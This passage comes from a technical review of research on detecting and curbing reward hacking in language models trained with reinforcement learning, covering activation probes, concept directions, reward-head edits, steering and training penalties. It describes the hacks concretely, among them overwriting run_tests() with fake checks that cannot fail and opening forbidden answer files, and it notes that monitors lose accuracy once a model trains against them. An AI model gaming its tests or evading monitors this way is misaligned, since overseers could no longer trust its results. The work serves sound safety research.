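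| Hacking data in the mixture | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were hacks. If a share p of the answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.95 when p is 90%. Oddly, Falcon and Qwen each have the same scores at 10% as at 90%, to three decimals. A small test set or a copying error could produce this.

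The training labels are a bigger concern, because they record which adapter wrote an answer, not whether it was a hack. The monitor could therefore have learned any difference between the two adapters, including tone or length. Both adapters answered the same prompts, so it can't tell them apart by subject, and its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it did detect hacking. A third adapter, trained on harmless data in an unusual style, would be a good check, since the monitor should not flag its answers.

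The timing of the signal within the reasoning varied by model. In Llama it was strongest early and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late for the 5% and 10% mixtures and stayed fairly level for the others. Each pattern held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that read only the start of the reasoning might therefore work on Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

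### Concept directions from sentences

Building directions from examples of hacking requires someone to have seen the hack already. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built directions from sentences unrelated to code and tested them on two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, that were learning to solve LeetCode problems. The models could exploit the same loophole as in this report's coding example, by overwriting run_tests(). Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3.

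Hacking developed in three phases, and did so with all five random seeds:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they wrote real checks that their own solutions then failed.
- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this soon dominated.

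The models seem to return to hacking when honest solutions earn too little reward. Phi kept solving easier problems and never returned to hacking, while the weaker Llama still did. Limiting the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update also made successful hacks appear earlier in both models. An auditor who counts only answers that pass the fake tests as hacks would label the hacking attempts in the first phase as honest failures.

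For each of three concepts (shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated), Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences. In one shortcut pair, both sentences say that a metric rewards closing support tickets. The speaker in the first plans to close tickets without fixing anything, and the speaker in the second plans to fix the problem. The concept's direction is the average difference in activations,

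*d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)*

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations at the last token of the two sentences in pair i. They used 60 pairs to build each direction and 20 to check it, and every direction ranked all 20 correctly.

Wu and Tang then rebuilt the directions from the models after training, both with and without the loophole. Cosine similarity with the original directions was at least 0.99 in every case. Reinforcement learning had hardly changed how the models represented these concepts, so an auditor who looked only for new directions would find nothing. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has.

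The average position of the models' answers along the shortcut direction rose with the hack rate in the hackable run and stayed flat in the clean one. The direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions for verbosity, formality and code style. The average position along the deception direction rose only modestly, and hacks overlapped a lot with other answers. Evaluation awareness rose somewhat in Phi and barely changed in Llama.

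Wu and Tang take this to mean that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, not deliberate deceit. The sentences used to build the directions weaken that conclusion. The published shortcut examples all describe gaming a metric, which is close to a definition of reward hacking. The deception examples describe hidden agendas and false appearances, and a model that openly replaces a test with a print statement need not have either. It is still impressive that a direction built from sentences about support tickets and surveys detected hacks in code. But this shows that the models connect this hack with gaming a metric, and is weaker evidence about whether they also represent it as deceptive.

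### Three precursors of hacking

Concept directions can also separate the different things a model learns before it hacks. Beigi and colleagues divide their coding model's understanding of the flawed tests into the abilities to assess a program's correctness, predict what the tests would accept and explain the exploit. To check whether these abilities were distinct, they had two language models score the model's answers about fixed programs from 0 to 5 on each ability, and correlated the scores. The adjusted figures below control for the checkpoint, the program's length, its test results and the type of exploit.

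| Pair of abilities | Rank correlation | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness, predicting the tests | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Assessing correctness, explaining the exploit | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Predicting the tests, explaining the exploit | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Beigi and colleagues conclude that the three abilities are related but distinct, because no two had a correlation above 0.85, their cutoff for calling abilities redundant. The abilities also appeared at different times. Assessing correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, predicting the tests at 47 and explaining the exploit at 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164.

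These results show that the three measurements differ, but a single underlying skill could produce much the same pattern. Explaining an exploit is harder than predicting that a program will pass, so a model that gradually got better at reasoning about tests would master prediction first. Until it also mastered explanation, many of its answers would score high on prediction and low on explanation. Comparing the three directions inside the model would test more directly whether the measurements reflect separate skills.

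The three abilities helped predict later hacking, whether or not they are separate. Some checkpoints hacked in under 5% of answers but often scored high on all three abilities when asked about hacked programs. Twenty steps later, their hack rate averaged 37%. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of answers but rarely scored high on all three reached only 25%.

### Whether different hacks share a component

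If every hack used the same direction, an auditor could label that direction once and look for it everywhere. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) examined whether hacks share a direction in reward models, where a hack is whatever earns an answer an undeserved score. They assembled 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one, covering 13 kinds of hack, such as citing false authority, dropping necessary caveats and answering a slightly different question.

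The reward models they studied calculate a score as w · h, where h is the final activation for an answer and w is a fixed list of weights called the reward head. For each kind of hack k, HARVE takes the pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the hacked answer. It averages the difference in activations, hacked minus good, and rescales the result to length 1. This gives a hacking direction vₖ. The method then edits the reward head:

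*w_new = w − αPw*

Here P projects onto the space spanned by the chosen hacking directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, those directions have no effect on the reward head's output. Liu and colleagues used values from 1.10 to 2.50, which make the reward model penalise what it used to reward.

Across eight reward models, the edit raised the rate at which they preferred the good answer by 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of hack it targeted. Liu and colleagues say the rate also rose on the other kinds in all eight models, but their results show small declines in three.

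To see what the hacks had in common, they estimated a *style direction*, s, by comparing the longest quarter of the good answers with the shortest quarter. They then split each hacking direction in two:

*vₖ = (vₖ · s)s + rₖ*

The first part lies along the common style direction, s. The remainder, rₖ, is at right angles to s and includes anything specific to that kind of hack. The average cosine similarity between vₖ and s was 0.40. At that similarity, style accounts for 0.40², or 16%, of vₖ's squared length.

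Liu and colleagues removed each part from the reward head and measured the change, in percentage points, in how often the models preferred the good answer:

| Part removed | Targeted hacks | Other hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Style direction | −0.81 | +0.13 |
| Remainders | +5.32 | +0.74 |
| Whole hacking directions | +16.67 | +2.07 |

Removing style did not help on average, and its effect on the targeted hacks ranged from −15.36 points in one model to +8.58 in another. Removing the remainders helped in all eight models. A shared tendency toward polished, elaborate answers therefore explains these failures poorly.

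Removing whole directions produces a much larger gain than the sum of the gains from removing each part separately. Liu and colleagues infer that hacking arises from directions that interact. But the same pattern can appear when the parts' effects are additive, because the measure depends only on which answer wins. Suppose a hacked answer gets 3 points for style and 4 for the remainder, and the good answer gets 2 points for better content. The hacked answer leads by 5. Removing style leaves it ahead by 2, and removing the remainder leaves it ahead by 1, so neither change alters the winner. Removing the whole direction takes away all 7 points, and the good answer wins by 2.

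The experiment also can't show that each kind of hack has its own mechanism. Even with style removed, two remainders could share something else, such as unwarranted confidence. The small effect on other hacks suggests that any overlap is limited, but the reward models already handled most of those hacks well and had little room to improve. It is safer for an auditor to assume that a direction learned from one kind of hack will miss others.

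### Large differences and large effects

The component that differs most between hacked and honest answers may not be the one that produces the hack. An auditor can rank features by *activation difference*, how much more active a feature is in one group of answers than in the other, or by *attribution*, which also accounts for how much the feature affects a chosen output. A common approximation of attribution multiplies the feature's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature gets stronger.

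In an invented example, the output is the log-odds that the coding model starts a fake test function:

| Feature | Honest answers | Hacked answers | Difference | Effect per unit | Difference in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fake test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The comments rank first by activation difference, but the fake test ranks first by attribution. The comments might appear because the model tends to explain its replacement function after deciding to write it.

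Attribution requires the auditor to choose an output to explain, so they must already have an example of the hack. It also relies on a gradient, which describes only the effect of small changes, so it can misestimate the effect of removing a feature entirely. Activation difference needs neither an output nor a gradient, so it is a reasonable way to draw up a first list of candidate features.

In a reward model with a linear head, attribution is exact, and Liu and colleagues' results show how much the two rankings can differ. They averaged the difference between hacked and good answers over all their training pairs and compared it with the reward head. The mean cosine similarity was −0.05, so the features that best distinguished the hacked answers added almost nothing to their reward. Using only the pairs in which the hacked answer scored higher raised the similarity to 0.24. Selecting pairs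 this way guarantees a positive similarity, but the result explains why HARVE builds its directions from them.

### Distance from normal answers

Labelled hacks are often scarce, but answers from before reinforcement learning are plentiful, so an auditor can use those answers as a reference and flag anything too far from them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. InfoRM is trained to keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest.

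The distance has to allow for how much normal answers vary. If s is an answer's compressed representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference answers, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

*D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)*

When the reference answers follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The tail probability,

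*p = 1 − F(D²)*

where F is that distribution's cumulative function, is then the chance that a normal answer would be at least as far out. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if p is below 0.01, and use the share of flagged answers to measure how severe the hacking is.

Suppose normal answers vary along two uncorrelated dimensions, with a mean of 0 on both and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. An answer at (3, 0) has a D² of 9 and a p of 1.1%, so it passes. An answer at (0, 2) is closer to the centre in ordinary distance, but its D² is 16 and its p is 0.03%, so the method flags it.

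Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label hacked answers, using criteria such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point of the question. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the hacked answers were consistently much further from the reference than the trained models' other answers. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The researchers did not see the same outliers in a standard reward model, so the method depends on InfoRM's compression.

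However, an outlier isn't necessarily a hack, because the distance only measures how unusual an answer is. Reinforcement learning is supposed to produce answers that the earlier model rarely gave. A correct solution to a problem that the base model never solved could be as unusual as a fake test. InfoRM doesn't remove this problem, since a much better answer should also stand out in a representation of what people prefer. This problem seems to have mattered little in the chat experiments, where ordinary answers stayed near the reference even as GPT-4 judged the models to have improved. It could matter more in programming, where training can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before. The test can also miss hacks that the base model already used, since they are part of the reference.

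Even with no hacking, the 0.01 threshold would flag about 1% of answers. Miao and colleagues also discard extreme points to make the data more nearly Gaussian. If that narrows the reference, the method will flag more than 1% of normal answers. An auditor could correct for both problems by running the test on held-out answers from a clean run and counting only how far the hackable run's flag rate exceeds the clean run's. If the auditor also used the clean run's answers as the reference, new skills that both runs had learned would look normal.

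### Intervening on a component

Examples, concepts and distances all show that a component accompanies hacking. To test whether the component contributes to hacking, an auditor can remove it. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing each activation h with h − (h · v)v and letting the model continue. To conclude that the component contributes, the auditor needs to see that hacking falls, that performance holds steady on tasks that offer no chance to hack, and that removing other directions has a smaller effect.

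Beigi and colleagues' experiment comes close to this standard. Removing the directions for all three precursors reduced hacking with little loss of coding accuracy. Removing random directions had less effect on hacking, and removing a direction for coding success cut accuracy from 0.61 to 0.44. But removing the precursor directions also suppressed partly correct programs that passed the flawed tests, and more programs failed. They therefore treat the result as evidence that the directions are involved in how the model responds to an evaluator, not as a clean repair.

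Removing Wu and Tang's shortcut direction was less successful. Suppressing it while the models wrote their training answers left hack rates of 72.3% for Phi and 53.4% for Llama, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% without intervention. Wu and Tang suggest that the models found a way around the blocked direction. Or the direction may mostly accompany the hack, so that blocking it leaves much of the cause in place.

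They had more success using the direction to lower the reward of suspicious answers, which brought the hack rates down to 24.9% and 15.1%. Phi's score on LeetCode, measured without the loophole, rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model trained without the loophole. This shows that the direction is a good detector, since a penalty works whenever it falls on the right answers, whatever caused them. (The published formula takes each answer's shortcut score from the last token of the prompt. Every answer to a prompt would then get the same score and the penalty would vanish, so the score presumably comes from the answer itself.)

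In October 2026, Meek, Cox and colleagues published the most realistic test of this kind, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They studied Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent that ran tools and worked for up to 120 turns. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the problem, so a model can pass them only by cheating. The model hacked 27% of these tasks and solved 75% of the original versions.

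The researchers divided the transcripts into pieces about a sentence long. Another language model, GLM-5, labelled the pieces in which the agent was hacking and those in which it explicitly declined to hack. For each label, the researchers took the average activation of the labelled pieces in a transcript and subtracted the average of the other pieces in that transcript. They then averaged these differences over 24 training transcripts, leaving out any without that label.

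The resulting "hack" and "decline" directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, although one might expect them to be opposites. Meek and colleagues point out that both kinds of sentence come when the agent has reached a decision, usually just before it calls a tool. If each direction has length 1, a similarity of 0.35 means that

*hack = 0.82 × shared + 0.57 × contrast*

*decline = 0.82 × shared − 0.57 × contrast*

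where the shared and contrast directions also have length 1 and are at right angles. The shared part accounts for 0.82², or about two-thirds, of the squared length of each. An auditor who compared hacking sentences with everything else would therefore get a direction that mostly marks the moment of decision. Subtracting "decline" from "hack" leaves only the contrast, and Meek and colleagues used that for their interventions.

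They reduced it only when it was unusually strong, a method they call *activation capping*. If an activation's component along the direction exceeds a threshold τ, capping lowers it to τ; otherwise it stays the same. With τ = 2, a component of 5 becomes 2 and a component of 1 stays at 1. Their interventions of this kind cut hacking to 3% or less, and capping did so without a significant loss on the original tasks. Giving the model written principles against reward hacking cut hacking to 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect instructions to weaken over long contexts.

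The most effective intervention was also the hardest to interpret. Meek and colleagues trained one vector directly to make hacking sentences less likely and honest ones more likely. Adding it eliminated hacking in the test, and the model solved 82% of the original tasks. A tool that translates directions into words linked the contrast direction to "trick" and "disguise" at one end and "confirm" and "correct" at the other. For the trained vector, it returned mostly digits and fragments of code. An auditor who kept only readable components would have discarded this vector. But its success doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it hacks, because any vector that blocked the behaviour would have met the training objective.

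The contrast direction may also represent something broader than hacking. Capping it reduced hacking on written tasks from School of Reward Hacks, after the researchers chose new thresholds using 91 of the 400 examples. They also pushed activations along it while the model wrote short stories in which a character faces an awkward question. The characters lied more often when the push was towards hacking and were somewhat more honest when it was away from hacking. If the direction represents dishonesty in general, it would still pass an intervention test for reward hacking, and an auditor who labelled it "the hack" would be describing it too narrowly. The experiments covered one model and a small number of labelled transcripts, and did not compare the model with an earlier version of itself, so they can't show whether training against a reward created or strengthened the direction.

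## Testing whether the decomposition adds anything

Once an auditor has labelled a component as the hack, the component's strength in each answer can be used to detect hacking. This detector is only useful if it finds hacks that simpler methods miss, works on unfamiliar data, and responds to hacking rather than something that happens to accompany it. If developers use it in training, it also has to stay accurate as the model changes. Few researchers have tested a full decomposition in these ways, so most of the evidence comes from probes and from language models that read transcripts. All these tests depend on the test cases resembling the hacks an auditor will meet, which nobody can guarantee for unknown hacks.

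### Simpler methods

In one small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO to evaluate arithmetic expressions. A planted bug made the grader also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this bug by itself, so the researcher put the wrong answer in the prompt as the result of a previous attempt, showed an example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions so that honest attempts often failed. Within about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0% to 100% and true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

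A linear probe on the model's activations then separated hacked from honest answers on new prompts with an AUC of 0.998. But the hacked answers were the number copied from the prompt, so a program that compared each answer with that number found every hack. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because ignoring minus signs makes the total larger. The probe also gave no early warning, with an AUC of 0.565 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

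The researcher then tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring several lines of working, which the grader didn't check. The model could have written fake working and copied the number at the end, but the hack rate never exceeded 6%, and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The researcher concluded that when a program can check the answers, hacks tend to be either obvious in the output or too rare for training to reinforce. This is plausible for a tiny model on a toy task, but a larger model might produce subtler hacks by chance.

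The same project shows why a concentrated change in activations is weak evidence of hacking. Before planting the bug, the researcher compared the base model with one trained on a sound grader. Training changed the weights by only about 0.03% but changed the last layer's activations by about 25%. Random weight changes of the same size moved the deep activations only about one-hundredth as much. In the early and middle layers, one direction accounted for 40% to 50% of the change in activations. The model had only got better at arithmetic, but an auditor who saw that direction might have suspected a hack.

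Language models can also describe how two models differ without access to their activations. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, using the two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, a sparse autoencoder finds the features whose frequency differs most, and a language model describes those features.

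A judge model then checked each description on 500 new prompts. A description's *frequency* is the share of prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and its *accuracy* is how often it names the right model in those cases. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a description of harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, so its accuracy was measured on just 17 prompts.

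The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency on all three pairs of models. The language-model method gave more general descriptions, such as "uses tables", while the autoencoder method listed the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave shorter answers than the original (an average of 68 tokens, compared with 496), though a simple token count would also have shown this.

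Neither method discovered that researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume its users were women. The model rarely revealed this assumption in its answers, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to its internal workings might have exposed it.

Defenders of decomposition could fairly reply that both experiments tested differences visible in the output, where simple methods have all the evidence they need. The autoencoder in the second experiment also processed only finished text, not the two models' own activations, so the result doesn't apply to crosscoders. Defenders still have to show that a decomposition can find a hack that the output conceals.

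Activations can still add something when the hack is visible. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing and running code. In some attempts the model could edit the tests, and in others only its solution. GPT-5.4 labelled most attempts from the final files, and a rule marked the rest as honest. The researchers tested the detectors on new problems by comparing shortcuts with honest attempts at the same problem, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising problems where the model often cheats.

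| Detector | All | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Both combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The file features record things like deleted test cases and expected outputs copied into the code. Overall, activations did no better than these features, since the difference of 0.002 is well within the margin of error. Activations did better when the tests were read-only and the shortcut had to be in the solution. Combining activations with the file features cut the chance of ranking an honest attempt above a shortcut from 1.5% to 0.3%.

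Activations can also be read before the model finishes writing. Halfway through the final round, the activation detector already had an AUC of 0.917. However, the labels came from the finished files, so a careful reader could have seen every shortcut in the experiment. The results therefore support using activations alongside simple checks, but do not show whether activations can reveal a hack that is not visible in the finished files.

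### Other sources and kinds of hack

A detector that works on one dataset may have learned that dataset's peculiarities. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 92,761 rows from eleven public datasets into a common format. Their main results cover 5,021 answers from six of those datasets. They asked six language models to read each transcript and estimate the probability of reward hacking. These models, which are not decompositions, provide a baseline that a decomposition should beat.

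The best AUC across all answers combined was 0.962, but most models were much less accurate on MALT and TRACE, two datasets of long transcripts in which agents use tools. The table omits Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the researchers could test it on MALT.

| Model | MALT and TRACE | Other four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 82.5% | 95.9% |
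| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Quan and colleagues caution that the gap may not be due to tool use, because the datasets also differ in length, subject, kinds of hack and methods of labelling. Accuracy also varied with the kind of hack. The first four models in the table were right in 98% to 100% of cases where the hack changed the code that calculates the reward, but in only 54% to 72% of cases where it manipulated the surrounding system, for example by altering a time limit. There were at most 43 cases of the second kind.

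Training a detector on several datasets helped on average, but not on every dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. On one dataset it rose from 0.745 to 0.984, but on School of Reward Hacks it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their activation monitor on School of Reward Hacks, so their monitor is also worth testing on other sources.

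Changing the format reduced performance more. A detector trained on open-ended answers had an AUC of 0.997 on new open-ended answers but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, where the same model had scored 0.587 before fine-tuning. Training on multiple-choice questions produced the same pattern in reverse.

Jiang and colleagues' original prompts told the model to pass the tests by any means. When they removed this encouragement from the read-only version, the share of attempts with a shortcut fell from about 22% to 0.9%. When shortcuts are rarer, a larger share of even a very accurate detector's flags are wrong. In the main test, the combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts and flagged 1% of honest attempts. At those rates, about 97% of its flags would be correct if 22% of attempts had shortcuts, but only 47% if 0.9% did.

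On the neutral prompt, the detectors that the researchers tried caught 70% to 87% of the shortcuts and flagged only 0.1% to 0.4% of honest attempts. The estimates are rough because there were only 37 shortcuts to find. The researchers did not try the combined detector on this prompt.

The definition of a hack can matter as much as the data. When the tests were editable, detectors trained only on successful exploits had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting any shortcut attempt, successful or not, and most were below chance. Their training labels counted failed attempts at cheating as honest. The same mistake would hide the first phase of hacking in Wu and Tang's experiment.

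### Confounds

Decompositions have their own confounds. For example, a crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. A detector can also separate hacked from honest answers using an accidental difference between them.

One researcher found this while testing *gradient routing*, which directs the updates from suspected hacks into a separate set of weights that developers can delete before release. The researcher built a hacking direction from about 20 pairs of hacked and clean solutions and used it to decide which updates to divert. Qwen3-4B was learning to solve LeetCode problems in the environment where it could overwrite the tests. To speed up the experiment, the researcher added about four ready-made hacked solutions to each batch for the first 30 steps.

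| Direction used for routing | Hack rate after deletion |
|---|---|
| Hacked against clean solutions | 0% |
| Vampires against werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9.4% |
| No routing | 32.3% |

The vampire direction was a placebo, so its success showed that something was wrong. The researcher's explanation is that the ready-made hacks came from outside the model, while the model had written all the other solutions itself. A direction could therefore work by separating outside text from the model's own, without distinguishing cheating from honest work. Adding a similar number of clean solutions from outside would have reduced this difference.

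The researcher then tested directions on solutions written entirely by the model. He or she scored them with F0.5, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision, because routing an honest solution into the deleted weights would discard what the model learned from it. No direction built without labels from the training run scored above 0.45. For gradients, the best such direction scored 0.44 and the placebo scored 0.37. A direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69 on activations, so even perfect labels did not produce a very precise detector.

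Wu and Tang's shortcut direction had a high AUC on the same loophole. The apparent contradiction may come from differences in the models, the stage of training and the measures. AUC doesn't depend on how common hacks are, so when hacks are rare, a detector can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags.

The researcher also started two adapters in opposite directions, one towards hacking and one towards clean solutions, hoping each would absorb the matching behaviour. Deleting the hacking adapter reduced the hack rate from 52.9% to 19.5%. But when the researcher swapped the starting directions, the hack rate after deletion was still only 22%. Much of the improvement may have come from deleting an adapter, whichever direction it started in.

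Written reasoning can be a confound too. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small transformer on Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of transcripts from agents working at a command line. The transformer turns each transcript into a list of 128 numbers. Training places two transcripts close together if they agree on whether the agent received the reward, hacked, and had instructions to hack. A logistic regression on those numbers then detects the hacks.

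On the transcripts where the two could be compared, this detector had an AUC of 0.965. GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.951 and cost perhaps ten thousand times as much per transcript. The next table uses a larger test set, which also includes agents that were told to hack but didn't.

| Agent's written reasoning | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.947 | 83% |
| Removed for the test only | 0.621 | 9% |
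| Removed for training and the test | 0.763 | 23% |

The detector relied heavily on what the agents wrote about their actions. The actions themselves contain more evidence than the detector learned to use, since language-model judges had an average AUC of 0.917 on Terminal-Wrench without seeing the agents' reasoning.

Relying on reasoning can be reasonable, because an agent may openly write that it plans to bypass a check. But the way the dataset was built is concerning. The hacking agents were instructed to hack, and a language model later rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions. Belenky and colleagues found that 34% of the rewritten transcripts still mentioned the instructions, and dropped them from the dataset.

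Every remaining hack contained rewritten text, but the dataset's description doesn't mention any rewriting of the honest transcripts. The detector might therefore have learned to recognise the rewriting. An auditor could check this by rewriting the honest transcripts in the same way.

Removing the reasoning can improve detection. In *RH-Detect*, it raised the AUC of the small Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of the stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950.

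### Use in training

Developers may want to penalise hacking during training as well as detect it afterwards. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. In the prompt, they gave only a range containing the target and told the model not to open a file that held the exact value. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero.

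The researchers then used a direction in activation space to penalise cheating. An attempt's score, M, is the highest value along that direction at any of its tokens. The new reward is

*r′ = r − λ(M − average M) / standard deviation of M*

where r is the original reward, and the average and standard deviation cover the 32 attempts at the same problem. With λ at its maximum of 0.4, an attempt one standard deviation above the average loses 0.4.

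Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and the honest solve rate reached 96% to 98%. A random direction had no effect. Dropping the peeking attempts from the updates worked in only one of three runs.

The penalty therefore didn't visibly hurt performance on this task, but "honest" only means that the model didn't open the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, and Fel and colleagues note that the model could also earn full reward by learning this pattern, so some of the high solve rate may come from that shortcut.

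Chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on, offer a better check because the pattern doesn't apply to them. The base model opened a forbidden file of best moves in 30% of attempts and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the number task, the figures were 99% and 1%. After training with the penalty, the models opened the file in at most 0.4% of attempts and solved 48% to 71% of the puzzles honestly.

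A signal may become less useful once a model trains against it, so the researchers retested their original probe after training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 when the penalty only changed the reward, and to 0.57 when training could also adjust the scored activations directly. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

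These tests used transcripts from the base model because the penalised models hardly ever peeked. They show that the trained models still represent forbidden actions differently from permitted ones when processing these transcripts, but not that a probe would detect a new hack by the trained models themselves. Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples, which an auditor may not have for an unknown hack.

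Jiang and colleagues also used their activation detector as a penalty. With ordinary training, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. A strong penalty cut this to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Only 16–17% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, which means many honest solutions were still wrong.

The penalty's effect depended heavily on its strength, λ. A pass earned 1, and the penalty subtracted λ times a detection score between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, a cheating solution that passed still earned at least 0.5, more than an honest failure. At that setting, 81% of passes involved cheating, almost the same as without a penalty. With λ at 10, a clearly detected cheat that passed earned about −9.

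A penalty based only on the 22 file features also worked, reducing cheating to 1.2% of passes. Developers could therefore have prevented most of the cheating in this experiment without using activations.

### A checklist for a proposed detector

1. Compare it with a string search, a few features of the output and a language model that reads the answers. Check whether adding it to these methods catches more hacks.
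2. Test it on datasets, kinds of hack and formats that it was not fitted to, and report each result separately.
3. Replace its direction with a random one and with one for an unrelated concept.
4. Make sure that hacked and honest examples come from the same model and have gone through the same editing, then repeat the test without the written reasoning.
5. Calculate its precision at the hack rate expected in use.
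6. If it supplies a training penalty, measure performance on the real task, look for other shortcuts, and test both the original detector and a refitted one on the trained model.

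## A worked audit of a coding model

An audit is easiest to follow on a model whose hacks are already known. The test-overwriting environment from the coding example works well here because the real tests can check every program. The environment and its results are real, but the numbers in the audit below are invented.

### The environment

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe the latest version of the environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They train Qwen3-4B, with its written reasoning switched off, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. They left out problems the model already solved in all 16 attempts, and it initially solved about 20% of the rest. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests.

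A fake run_tests() receives the same reward as a correct solution. Some fakes compare the program's output with wrong expected answers that match the program's mistakes. Others define a helper called assertEqual that never raises an error.

When the researchers evaluate the trained model, they replace the name run_tests with one of eleven others, such as verify_answer. A model that had only memorised the old name would then fail to hack.

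The clean runs also leave out the prompt sentence that names run_tests(), so some of the difference between clean and hackable models could come from that sentence. An auditor who built the comparison from scratch could keep the sentence in both kinds of run. In the clean runs, the environment would define the real run_tests() after the model's code, so that the model's code could not replace it.

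### What counts as a hack

Wong and colleagues sort answers into five categories:

| Label | Overwrites the tests | Passes its own tests | Passes the real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | – | Yes |
| Incorrect | No | – | No |
| Attempted hack | Yes | No | No |
| Hack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct, with attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In their SimHack work, Deng and colleagues apply a stricter rule to the same loophole. They call a replacement test harmful if it accepts a placeholder program that returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or is weaker than the real tests. An answer with a harmful replacement counts as a hack even if its program is correct. If the replacement tests were harmful in all the answers that were correct but overwrote the tests (14% of the total), the trained model's hack rate would rise from 79% to 93% without any change in the model.

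Neither rule measures intent. A model might solve a problem and then add a run_tests() that honestly checks the two examples in the prompt. The stricter rule would count that answer as a hack because those checks are weaker than the dozens of real ones.

Labelling only full hacks can miss behaviour that matters. When Wong and colleagues removed every full hack from the training updates, four of ten runs still learned to hack. The updates still included other answers that overwrote the tests, so training could still reinforce overwriting. An auditor should therefore report two rates, one for full hacks and one for all answers that overwrite the tests.

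### How much the runs vary

Wong and colleagues trained ten hackable runs for 400 steps each, using different random seeds, which changed the order of the problems. They count a run as having hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers, and all ten runs met this criterion.

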